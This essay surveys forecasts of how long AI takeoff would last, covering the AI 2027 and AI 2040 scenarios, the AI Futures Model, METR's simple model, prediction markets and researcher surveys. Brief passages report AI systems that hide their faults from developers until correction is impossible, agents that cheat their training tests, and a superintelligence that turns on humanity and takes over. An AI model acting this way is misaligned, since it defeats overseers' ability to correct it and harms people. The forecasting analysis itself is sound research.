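In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would lead to an automated coder (AC) in mid-2027. Kokotajlo noted that progress at 60% would lead to one in early 2028. These estimates of a slower pace may already be out of date, because the same forecasters' November 2026 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the year in the original scenario.

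### *AI 2040* and a deliberate delay

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The method resembles that of *AI 2027*, but the purpose is different. The group calls this method "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare describes as testing a policy by working out in detail how it might operate.

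The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, sets out the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, after several alarming advances in AI, the two governments agree to regulate it jointly. They track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s they gradually raise a shared limit on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, which is roughly Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). They keep these systems in secure data centers and use them to work on making stronger AI safe. Superintelligence follows only after that work succeeds, around 2040.

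Most of the extra time therefore falls between the first dangerous capability and superintelligence, and about five years of it come after AI has reached expert level. In *AI 2027* the step from SAR to superintelligence takes four months. In a podcast interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains why he thinks a few months are too few. Developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. An AI system that understands its situation might also hide its faults until people can no longer correct them, so developers can't rely on noticing and fixing each failure. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but thinks that a very large number of trustworthy, human-level AI researchers might do it in a few years.

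The delay also changes the order in which the capabilities arrive. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes before the robot economy. In *AI 2040*, robots are already putting up apartment buildings in the 2030s, years before superintelligence exists, so a superintelligence that turned against people in 2040 might not need two further years to build its own industry. The slowdown makes the interval much longer, but it may remove the part that comes after superintelligence. This is still an improvement if people lose control when superintelligence arrives, because they could do little to correct the situation after that.

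But a long pause can shorten the rest of the interval if the agreement fails. Companies would keep adding chips during the pause, so a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, according to Kokotajlo, and takeoff would be faster than if nobody had paused. The plan calls for destroying the data centers built since the deal if it breaks down. Hidden chips are also a danger. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a country secretly using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan has a target date.

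The authors give a plan of this kind a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The year 2040 therefore should not be averaged with other forecasts of superintelligence. *AI 2040* is more useful as its authors' estimate of how much time safety requires, which is far more than the nine months in their earlier story.

### Slower paths

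The AI Futures Project wrote both of these scenarios, so they share many assumptions. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures so that policymakers can test a policy against all of them. They range from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The Centre consulted several outside experts and exchanged informal feedback with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, so any similarity between the fast scenarios is not independent confirmation.

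An intelligence explosion would produce a short interval for the same reason as in *AI 2027*. In the slow-progress scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, training AI agents requires hand-made tests that the agents learn to cheat. The agents make basic errors and lose track of long jobs. Companies need years to fit AI into complicated work because each use requires customization, security checks and staff training, and investors lose patience. An AI system might still become good enough at hacking to do severe harm in this scenario, and the interval would then begin with no clear end.

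The technical half of this scenario fits 2026 badly. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI already made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that this gain was doubling every five months. The half about adoption has held up better, since companies can be slow to change how they work however good the AI is.

Adoption is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organizations as separate stages, each with its own limits on its speed. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings, reorganize the work and retrain their staff.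 In medicine and other fields where errors can kill, safety requirements slow adoption further. Some knowledge also comes only from using a product in the real world, where mistakes can do serious harm, so developers have to expand gradually, as they did with self-driving cars.

Alexander describes the general form of this disagreement in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics see one set of bottlenecks on AI progress, such as computing power, and another on automation, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories. With both in place, AI gets a little better, automates a little more of the economy, including chip production, and uses the results to improve a little again, so takeoff lasts for decades. *AI 2027* mostly removes the first set, on the grounds that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. About half of AI progress since 2020 came from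 better algorithms. The scenario keeps a much weaker form of the second set, which accounts for the two or three years between superintelligence and the killing of humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies mostly to the end of the interval. Slow adoption would delay AI control of factories, power grids and armies, but it offers little protection against hacking, because an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt AI. If they are right about adoption, the interval could be decades long even if AI is already capable of dangerous hacking. Their argument is weakest where it assumes that institutions will stay as cautious as they are now. In *AI 2027*, both governments waive their rules because each fears the other's weapons, and officials hand decisions to AI because its advice is better than anyone else's. If governments act this way, the speed of adoption will depend more on their fear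 of falling behind than on the difficulty of reorganizing a factory.

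## Models of the time from automated coding to superintelligence

An AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for factories or ministries to adopt it. Several forecasters have therefore tried to estimate how long takeoff would last inside such a company, from the automation of coding to superintelligence (ASI). Their figures cover only part of the interval if AI becomes capable of dangerous hacking before it automates coding, or if a catastrophe also requires robots.

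### The calculation behind *AI 2027*

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) split the path from superhuman coder (SC) to ASI into three steps: SC to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and SIAR to ASI. An SIAR's lead over the best human researchers is twice those researchers' lead over the median researcher at a leading AI company. To estimate each step's length, they divided the time that people alone would need, with a fixed supply of chips, by a research speedup that grows over the step.

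They thought people would need about four years to get from SC to SAR. An SC makes research 5 times as fast, and a SAR makes it 25 times as fast. At a constant speedup of 5, four years of work would take 9.6 months, and at 25 it would take less than two. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the speedup grows exponentially in between, so each year's worth of human work raises it by about half:

| Human work | Speedup at the start | Speedup at the end | Calendar time |
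| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 5 | 7.5 | 60 days |
| Second year | 7.5 | 11.2 | 40 days |
| Third year | 11.2 | 16.7 | 27 days |
| Fourth year | 16.7 | 25 | 18 days |

The whole step takes 145 days, or 0.4 years. In general, if people would need H years and the speedup grows from s₀ to s₁, the calendar time in years is

H × (1/s₀ − 1/s₁) / ln(s₁/s₀)

The published median is a little shorter, at 0.3 years, because the forecasters gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR. Counting those cases as zero lowers the median human time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to four months.

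The same formula reproduces the medians for the other two steps. From SAR to SIAR, 19 years of human work with a speedup growing from 25 to 250 takes 3.6 months. From SIAR to ASI, 95 years of work with a speedup growing from 250 to 2,000 takes 1.9 months. The medians for the three steps add up to less than ten months, but the median for the whole path is 13 months because each step has some chance of taking very long, and one slow step is enough to make the whole path slow. The 80% range for SC to ASI runs from three months to more than 70 years.

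Most of the inputs are judgments. For example, the forecasters thought an SC would write code perhaps 100 times as fast as people do, but experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. They listed ways almost unlimited coding could save time or chips, guessed a factor for each, and multiplied them to get 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave 417 for a SAR. They rejected that as too high and used 25, which was close to the results of two methods based on small surveys. One survey asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

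An error in the SAR's speedup would not change the first step much. Even if the speedup were 417, the four years of work would take about two months instead of five. The estimates of human time matter more, especially for the later steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland got their 19 years for the step from SAR to SIAR by assuming that people need 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to build a SAR. Total research effort grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so the total has to grow by 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. If a SAR took 10 more years to build instead of 5, the total would have to grow by 2² = 4, from 20 years to 80. That would add 60 years of work, and the step from SAR to SIAR would take 11 months instead of 3.6.

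For the last step, their 80% range of human time is 2.4 to a million years. They suspected the upper figure was too high. They also left out growth in computing power, which would shorten the slow cases, and uncertainty about the speedups. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected a slower start, with medians of 0.55 years from SC to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR.

The best-known critique of the *AI 2027* models is by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. It addresses the companion forecast of when an SC would arrive, but part of it also applies to the takeoff forecast, because both forecasts interpolate between two speedups. Running the interpolation backward, titotal found it implied that AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the real gain at 3–30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the speedups looked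 reasonable to them, though they hadn't studied this part of the critique closely. When the group rebuilt its model later in 2025, it found a bug in the old interpolation and concluded that the method had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before SC. Correcting this and accounting for ideas getting harder to find delayed the predicted SC date by about two years.

The SC-to-SAR calculation is less vulnerable to this mistake. If the speedups at both ends are right, the step takes between two and ten months, however the speedup changes in between.

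### The AI Futures Model

The group released its replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It no longer asks how long people would need for each step. Instead it simulates a loop:

1. The computing power used to train an AI, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, gives its "effective compute", which stands for how capable it is.
2. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding, and its research taste improves.
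3. Coding labor and chips together determine how many experiments the company can run. Research taste determines how much it learns from each one.
4. The results make the software more efficient, though each further gain takes more effort. The next AI has more effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The equations stay the same throughout, but different parts of the loop matter at different times, so the group describes three stages.

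The first stage ends when AI automates coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder (AC), and it determines when takeoff begins. In the original version, the AC's date depended on the METR time horizon it would need, and the forecasters disagreed widely about that horizon. Kokotajlo started with tasks that take a person three years, while Lifland's estimate was about 125 years.

The second stage runs from AC to SAR. Extra coding labor helps less and less during this stage, because chips limit the number of experiments and large numbers of coders get in each other's way. In the model, 100 times as much coding labor has only about the same effect as making coders ten times as fast. Progress then depends mainly on research taste. If the first AC already chooses experiments as well as a good human researcher, this stage is short. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecasts were 2030 for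 AC and 2031 for SAR.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. In some runs, ASI follows SAR within months. In others, self-improvement stalls and ASI arrives only after the company gets more chips.

### Does each doubling come faster?

Research taste largely determines which of these happens. The forum post *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* applies the idea of ever-faster doublings to research taste. If an AI doubles its taste faster the second time than the first, progress can keep accelerating.

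The forecasters measure this with b, the length of each doubling of the research speedup divided by the length of the previous doubling. The doublings get shorter if b is below 1 and longer if it is above 1. The *AI 2027* calculation implied a b of about 0.7. The new model gives a b of 1.2 with Lifland's median settings, counting only improvements in research taste.

The 1.2 comes from two estimates. Research taste doubles each time the software becomes about 16 times as efficient. By then the easiest ideas have run out, so another 16-fold gain takes 2.4 times as much research effort. Because the AI also has twice the taste, the next doubling of taste takes 2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2 times as long. In symbols, b = 2^(β/m − 1), where β is how quickly ideas get harder to find (0.315) and m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute (0.248).

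Here is what the two values do to five doublings, which multiply the research speedup by 32, if the first doubling takes four months:

| Doubling | b = 0.7 | b = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Third | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Fifth | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| All five | about 11 months | about 30 months |

The difference grows quickly after that. Another five doublings would take less than two months at b = 0.7 and more than six years at b = 1.2. If the full combination requires a vastly superhuman AI rather than a modestly superhuman one, the interval can be years longer when b is high but is hardly any longer when b is low.

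The 30 months is too long as an estimate of takeoff because it leaves out growth in the company's computing power, which the AI Futures Model includes. Better coding also helps a little. Suppose, for illustration, that these two effects together reduced the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's by a quarter, compared with taste alone. The effective b would be 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, and the five doublings would take about 16 months.

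Most of the change from 0.7 to 1.2 came from a lower estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. The group based the new estimate on how quickly AI systems had moved from ordinary to top human performance on other measures. This evidence is indirect, and using it assumes that taste improves the way those measured abilities did. One reader of the model's documentation objected that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that old lessons become less useful as the field moves on. If so, an AI would need a constant supply of new experiments just to maintain its taste, and b would be higher.

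When each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, an awkward property that titotal pointed out in the forecast of SC's arrival. In one version of that forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite on the same date even if it starts at a nanosecond. In the b = 0.7 column, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ 0.3, or just over 13 months.

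A curve of this kind can still be a good approximation over a limited range, as titotal accepts. The AI Futures Model also puts a ceiling on intelligence, though the ceiling rarely has much effect before ASI. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but defended the general idea by arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks.

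titotal's more damaging point was that quite different curves fit the same data. Two curves with three parameters each matched METR's measurements almost equally well, yet one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Takeoff is harder still, because nobody has any measurements from after the automation of coding. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on its start, and that he expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year.

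### The range of outcomes

With Lifland's settings, b was below 1 in 38% of the model's runs and below 0.7 in 17%. About 38% of the runs went from SC to ASI at least as fast as the *AI 2027* calculation's median. So the new model's typical takeoff is much slower, but one of about a year is still well within its range. Very slow takeoffs are less common than in the *AI 2027* calculation, because a company whose software research stalls can still add chips.

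The time from automated coding to superintelligence was less than one year in 26% of the runs and less than three years in 43%, with a median of about five years. Lifland then used his judgment to adjust these figures to 30% within one year and 60% within three, with a median of two years. Kokotajlo's median was a year and a half.

The adjustment cuts the model's median from five years to less than half that, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the reader accepts Lifland's reasons for it. The two main reasons are sensible. First, the model leaves out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design and production, which might matter even within a year. Second, it assumes that companies would keep doing the same kinds of research, whereas a company with vast amounts of AI labor could switch to work that needs fewer experiments. Lifland also thought that unknown errors in the model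 probably meant takeoff would be slower than it predicted, but gave this less weight.

In the model, takeoffs that start early tend to be fast. Among the runs that reached SC in 2027, 35% had a b below that of the *AI 2027* calculation, twice the share among all runs. One reason is that some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after SC. The forecasters also specified that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in research taste, so part of the link is an assumption.

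The link is stronger because the forecasters expect computing power to grow more slowly in later years. When one of the model's builders delayed AC to January 2040 by changing how fast the time horizon grew, without changing anything about research taste, the time from AC to ASI rose to about 4.2 years, compared with 2.7 years for an earlier AC.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure that a later AC date implies a slower takeoff. If AC takes a long time to arrive, companies will have built up enormous numbers of chips by then. The first AI systems to cross the threshold may also use those chips wastefully, which would leave them plenty of easy improvements to find. Takeoff would then be very fast. This matters to anyone reassured by a late AC date, because the extra years would come before takeoff and very little time would remain once it began.

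### A model with eight parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, presents a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa mainly objected to the larger model's dependence on the time horizon. In that model, changing the single parameter for whether doublings of the time horizon get easier could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

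Kwa models the share of AI research that AI can do directly, and estimates that it was 25–50% in January 2026. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%. Going from 50% to 73% takes the same proportional growth in effective compute as going from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. At the middle of Kwa's range, each step takes about 17-fold growth, or 13 months at the growth rate of early 2026. Going from 50% to 99% would therefore take around five years if progress didn't accelerate. With acceleration included, and a slower increase in computing power after 2029, Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

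This model can't estimate the length of takeoff, and METR presents it as a forecast of when AC or SAR might arrive. It leaves out superhuman research taste, which drives the later part of takeoff in the larger model. Without it, automation raises research output only modestly. When AI does 99% of the work, people can concentrate on the other 1%, so their labor goes 100 times as far. But research also depends on computing power, and with values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, the hundredfold gain in labor multiplies research output by only about 2.6. In most runs, output still grows to between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, but much of the increase comes from additional chips.

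If automation spreads gradually from half of the research to nearly all of it, as Kwa describes, takeoff also has no single start date.

Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions and spent about 15 hours on the project, so 2032 is not a confident central estimate. METR's later assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic suggests an earlier date. The 2032 date is less robust than the finding that even a simple, conservative model reaches almost complete automation of AI research within a decade. METR judges that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

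Kwa also questioned how the larger model extends research taste beyond the human range. In the model, a researcher about three standard deviations above the median learns 3.7 times as much from each experiment. By the same rule, an AI at nine standard deviations would learn about 50 times as much, and Kwa had no idea whether that was realistic. The forecasters answered that the rule roughly matched a survey of 12 people, and that in the model the gains level off as AI approaches the ceiling on taste. But the survey covers only differences between human researchers, so it can't be used to confirm the rule far above the human range.

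The builders replied that a handful of the parameters have most of the effect. They later switched to coding uplift, which reduced the dependence on the time horizon.

### Earlier starts and shorter takeoffs

The group has revised its forecasts several times. Some revisions moved the start of takeoff, some changed its length, and a few did both. For example, with Lifland's settings, the models that replaced the *AI 2027* models in December 2025 put the median for SC about five years later and forecast a slower takeoff.

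In April 2026, the medians for AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) both moved about a year and a half earlier, so the interval between them hardly changed. The AI Futures Project's reasons for the shift were nearly all about coding. METR's time horizon was doubling faster than the forecasters had thought, and Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon required for AC from three years to one because Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 had performed impressively. Small changes to Kokotajlo's takeoff settings made his forecast takeoff slightly faster.

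But if AI systems could already hack at a dangerous level by then, the interval had already begun, and the revision shortened the remaining time by a year and a half.

The August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues changed how the model estimates both the start and the length of the interval. For the start, they extended the trend in coding uplift. In an example based on Kokotajlo's estimates, AI already makes engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over normal speed, and an AC would make them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which gives a start date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier, November 2027, partly because the doublings get shorter in the full model.

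The estimated takeoff length changed because Lifland and colleagues added retraining to the simulation. The earlier version assumed that a company could use a software improvement as soon as it found one, but the company often has to train a new AI first. Including these training runs made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Training time slows the fast cases most, as the example with b = 0.7 shows. Suppose training kept any doubling from taking less than two months. The first five doublings would take 12.8 months instead of 11.1, but the first ten would take 22.8 months instead of 13. At b = 1.2, the limit would make no difference because every doubling already takes at least four months. In the same update, Lifland slightly raised the estimates for how fast AI's research taste improves and how much good taste is worth, and both changes push toward a faster takeoff.

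In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to forecast a much earlier start, with a SAR likely during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows down. They checked that date with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated give late 2027. Researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028, although they may overestimate the speedup. None of these methods accounts for AI speeding up research further before SAR, so their dates may be too late. They also stop at SAR, so they don't estimate how long takeoff lasts.

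Two other methods provide evidence about the length of the interval. The first is a simple model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff. It gives superintelligence in about a year, assuming that better software is enough to make progress accelerate without extra chips. The second is the filtered version of the AI Futures Model, which keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate of the current speedup.

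Those runs are a small and unusual part of the model's output. Almost by construction, they have strong feedback from automation, which also makes takeoff fast. That could well be correct, but a model that gave so little weight to what METR reported may be wrong in other ways too. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why it missed. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

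Even so, the TED-AI forecast limits how long the interval can be in many futures. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028, less than 14 months after their November 10 update. If AC had not arrived by the date of the update, the time from AC to TED-AI must be under 14 months in all of those futures. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AC would lead to ASI within a year. Because TED-AI is less demanding than ASI, the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much shorter Lifland now expects takeoff to be.

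Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the dates dramatically, and the examples with different values of b show this. He thinks safety plans should be designed to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later.

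### From research ability to other abilities

These models follow the ability to do AI research. Hacking and persuasion enter only through a rough conversion at the end.

In the *AI 2027* calculation, the conversion is part of the step from SIAR to ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an AI vastly better than people at AI research would need an improvement about half as large as the one from SAR to SIAR to be as good at every other cognitive task. They expected much of its research skill to carry over to other fields. After adding the other requirements for ASI, they estimated that the whole step would be 1.5 times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR at the median, with an 80% range from 0.3 to 7.5 times. The AI Futures Model also derives TED-AI and ASI from research ability, and its builders describe that part as very rough.

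In both models, every cognitive ability reaches expert level when TED-AI arrives, so neither can represent a case in which hacking reaches that level two years before persuasion. An analyst who wants separate dates for these abilities needs another source.

The conversion could also be too optimistic. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in every field. If Reed is right, a SAR might keep improving at AI research for a long time while lagging in some ability that a takeover requires. The models' figures would still describe how fast AI research speeds up, but the full combination would come later than their ASI dates.

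The model does not cover robotics. An AI qualifies as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The test for ASI covers the same jobs at a much higher standard. An AI could pass both tests without doing any physical work, so if the full combination includes self-sufficiency, the time needed to build robots and factories has to come from a separate forecast.

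## Forecasting platforms and expert surveys

Forecasting platforms and surveys draw on hundreds or thousands of people, whereas a handful of people built the takeoff models, and several of them work together.

### From weak AGI to superintelligence

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the Metaculus user casens (2021) asked other users how much time will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Forecasters distribute probability over intervals from one day to 600 months, and can also assign some to shorter or longer intervals.

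The interval starts when a single AI system passes every test for weak AGI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists two of these tests: solving the math part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The interval ends when an AI can do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of those people, either directly or through other systems it designs.

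This test is harder than ASI as defined for the takeoff models in that it includes physical tasks, but easier in that the AI only has to match the best humans, while ASI has to be much better than them. The test also doesn't require self-sufficiency. An AI that can design a first-rate robot plumber doesn't yet have the millions of robots it would need to keep an economy running.

The median has moved a good deal in two years:

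| Date | Median (months) | Middle half of the forecast (months) | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 48 | – | – |
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1–141.6 | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2–120 | 320 |
| August 2025 | 36.4 | 9.7–164 | 332 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5–135 | 332 |
| Earlier in 2026 | 34.5 | about 9–120 | – |
| October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5–117 | 357 |

The latest median is a third lower than the median of casens's question in November 2024, but much of the month-to-month movement looks like noise. Between July and August 2025 the Metaculus median rose by more than a fifth while only 12 people joined. By October it had fallen by a tenth, though nobody else had joined. New evidence about superintelligence seems unlikely to explain such swings, so a difference of a few months between two snapshots of the median means little.

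The forecasters have not become more certain as their median has fallen. In November 2024 the upper quartile was about 12 times the lower quartile, and in October 2026 it was about 14 times. In July 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance to an interval of more than 50 years. Even if all of those intervals lasted only 50 years, they would add 73 months to the mean, so the mean was above six years when the median was two and a half.

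In October 2026 the median forecast date for weak AGI was September 2027. By then AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The forecast date is probably this late because somebody has to run one system through an odd collection of older tests under the exact rules. If so, the 28 months, which are counted from weak AGI, may leave out the beginning of the interval.

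### A superintelligence that only answers questions

An older Metaculus question starts from the same event but has an endpoint that is easier to reach. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett asked in 2020 how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent oracle would arrive. An oracle is an AI that answers questions but does not act in the world. The median forecast was 19.7 months in late 2024, 19.1 in early 2025 and 22.4 in October 2025.

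It makes sense for the oracle to come sooner than full superintelligence, but it is harder to explain why the two forecasts moved in opposite directions. From late 2024 to October 2025, the median for the oracle rose by about three months, while the median for full superintelligence fell by nearly ten. The difference between them shrank from about 22 months to 10. Perhaps forecasters decided that the ability to act in the world would follow more quickly from knowing the answers. But only 240 people had answered the oracle question, and the two groups of forecasters may overlap little.

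The difference between an oracle and an agent matters less for the interval than it seems, because a person could ask a superintelligent oracle how to disable a power grid. But an AI takeover needs a system that acts, so the forecast date for an oracle is a better guide to severe misuse than to the full combination.

### The two general-AI dates

Metaculus users also forecast dates for weak AGI and for a stricter "general AI". The stricter version has to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. It also needs robotic skills, such as assembling a complicated model car from the instructions.

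| Date | Weak AGI | General AI, with robotics | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | about 4 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The difference between the two dates nearly halved in a year. Most of the recent change came from the later date, which moved more than two years earlier between the June and October 2026 Metaculus snapshots, while the weak AGI date moved by nine months. Forecasters now seem to expect robots to trail the rest of AI by less, although the longer Turing test may account for part of the difference.

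Like the older medians compared on LessWrong, these dates are inconsistent with the direct forecast. In October 2026, the dates put general AI 38 months after weak AGI, but the direct forecast put superintelligence only 28 months after weak AGI.

### Bets on a six-month gap

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One of its markets is on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months. Monthly polls of Manifold's users determine both dates. The interval begins in the first month when more respondents answer yes than no to whether weak AGI exists, and ends when the same happens for superintelligence. The polls define neither term, except that the system need not handle physical objects.

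The market's creator preferred a community's judgment to criteria chosen by one person. This avoids the *Montezuma's Revenge* problem, but the market then measures when people change their minds about whether AGI exists. A third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed when the market opened. If the others raise their standards with each better model, a majority may accept that AGI exists only when superintelligence is close, and the measured gap will be short however gradual the progress was.

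A stricter market, Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, requires superintelligence to follow AGI within six months and cause major social, political or environmental disruption in that time. Traders at one point gave this a 20% chance of happening before 2030. That figure is the chance of both an early AGI and a short gap. If the chance of AGI before 2030 was 60%, for example, the chance of a short gap once AGI had arrived would be one in three.

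The market's exact prices are unreliable. Traders put the chance of a fast takeoff before 2026 slightly below the chance of one before 2025, even though any takeoff before 2025 is also before 2026, and the chances of "before 2030" and "after 2030 or never" added up to 104%.

Manifold also has a copy of the stricter Metaculus question. The copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gave an expected year of 2036, while the Metaculus median was 2030. Much of the difference may arise because an expected year is a mean, and very late dates raise a mean more than a median.

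### Weak reasons to update

Metaculus awards points for accuracy only after a question resolves. The superintelligence question closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200, and the oracle question runs a century longer. Both can resolve earlier if the events happen sooner. If weak AGI arrived in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months later, forecasters would have their scores by early 2030. But someone who expects the step from weak AGI to superintelligence to take 60 years will never receive the points for being right, and so has little reason to revise the forecast each time a new model appears.

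The level of activity fits this, as the weak AGI question gained 117 comments between October 2025 and October 2026 and the superintelligence question gained two. Even on the busier page, the analysis is not always careful. In October 2025, one of the top factors users had voted for in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was a joke about an AI going to art school in Vienna.

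Points are an even worse incentive for forecasts of disaster. Nobody can collect them after human extinction, so a forecaster who gives extinction a high probability can only lose points. In October 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. A year earlier, 104 forecasters on a related question had put the existential risk from AGI at 40% if it arrived between 2025 and 2029. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors and can take longer than five years.

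Vague endpoints also make it less worthwhile to estimate the interval carefully, because a forecaster who thinks hard about AI progress can still lose to someone who better guesses how a moderator will interpret "any task". The 28-month median still has some value, since most forecasters probably answer honestly. But it deserves less trust than Metaculus forecasts of events a few months away, which people revise often and can soon check against outcomes.

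### What AI researchers expected

Surveys partly avoid the problem of self-selected forecasters because their organizers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, covering 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey of AI researchers. The respondents' combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. The respondents therefore placed roughly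 two decades between AI that can do a substantial coding job alone and AI that outperforms humans at everything.

The typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, but about a 25% chance of beating people at every task by the early 2030s. AI research is one of those tasks, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. People apparently give later dates when asked about a particular job than when asked about AI in general.

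Survey respondents also judged an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The typical respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly right. Many researchers who expected powerful AI to be decades away therefore thought that progress might be very fast once it arrived, so that the interval could be short even if it started late.

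The best-known gap in the survey is between the dates for all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116). This gap shrank from 104 years to 69 in a single year, as the dates in the 2022 round were 2060 and 2164. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

The 69-year gap between the median dates is mostly evidence that wording changes answers, and it should not serve as a forecast of the interval. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can do every job. Some respondents may have been thinking of work that people want a human to do, such as a priest's, but that could justify a delay for a few jobs, hardly 69 years for all of them. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as a forecast of deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap a measure of how slowly the economy adopts AI, but the researchers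 forecast only when all occupations would become fully automatable.

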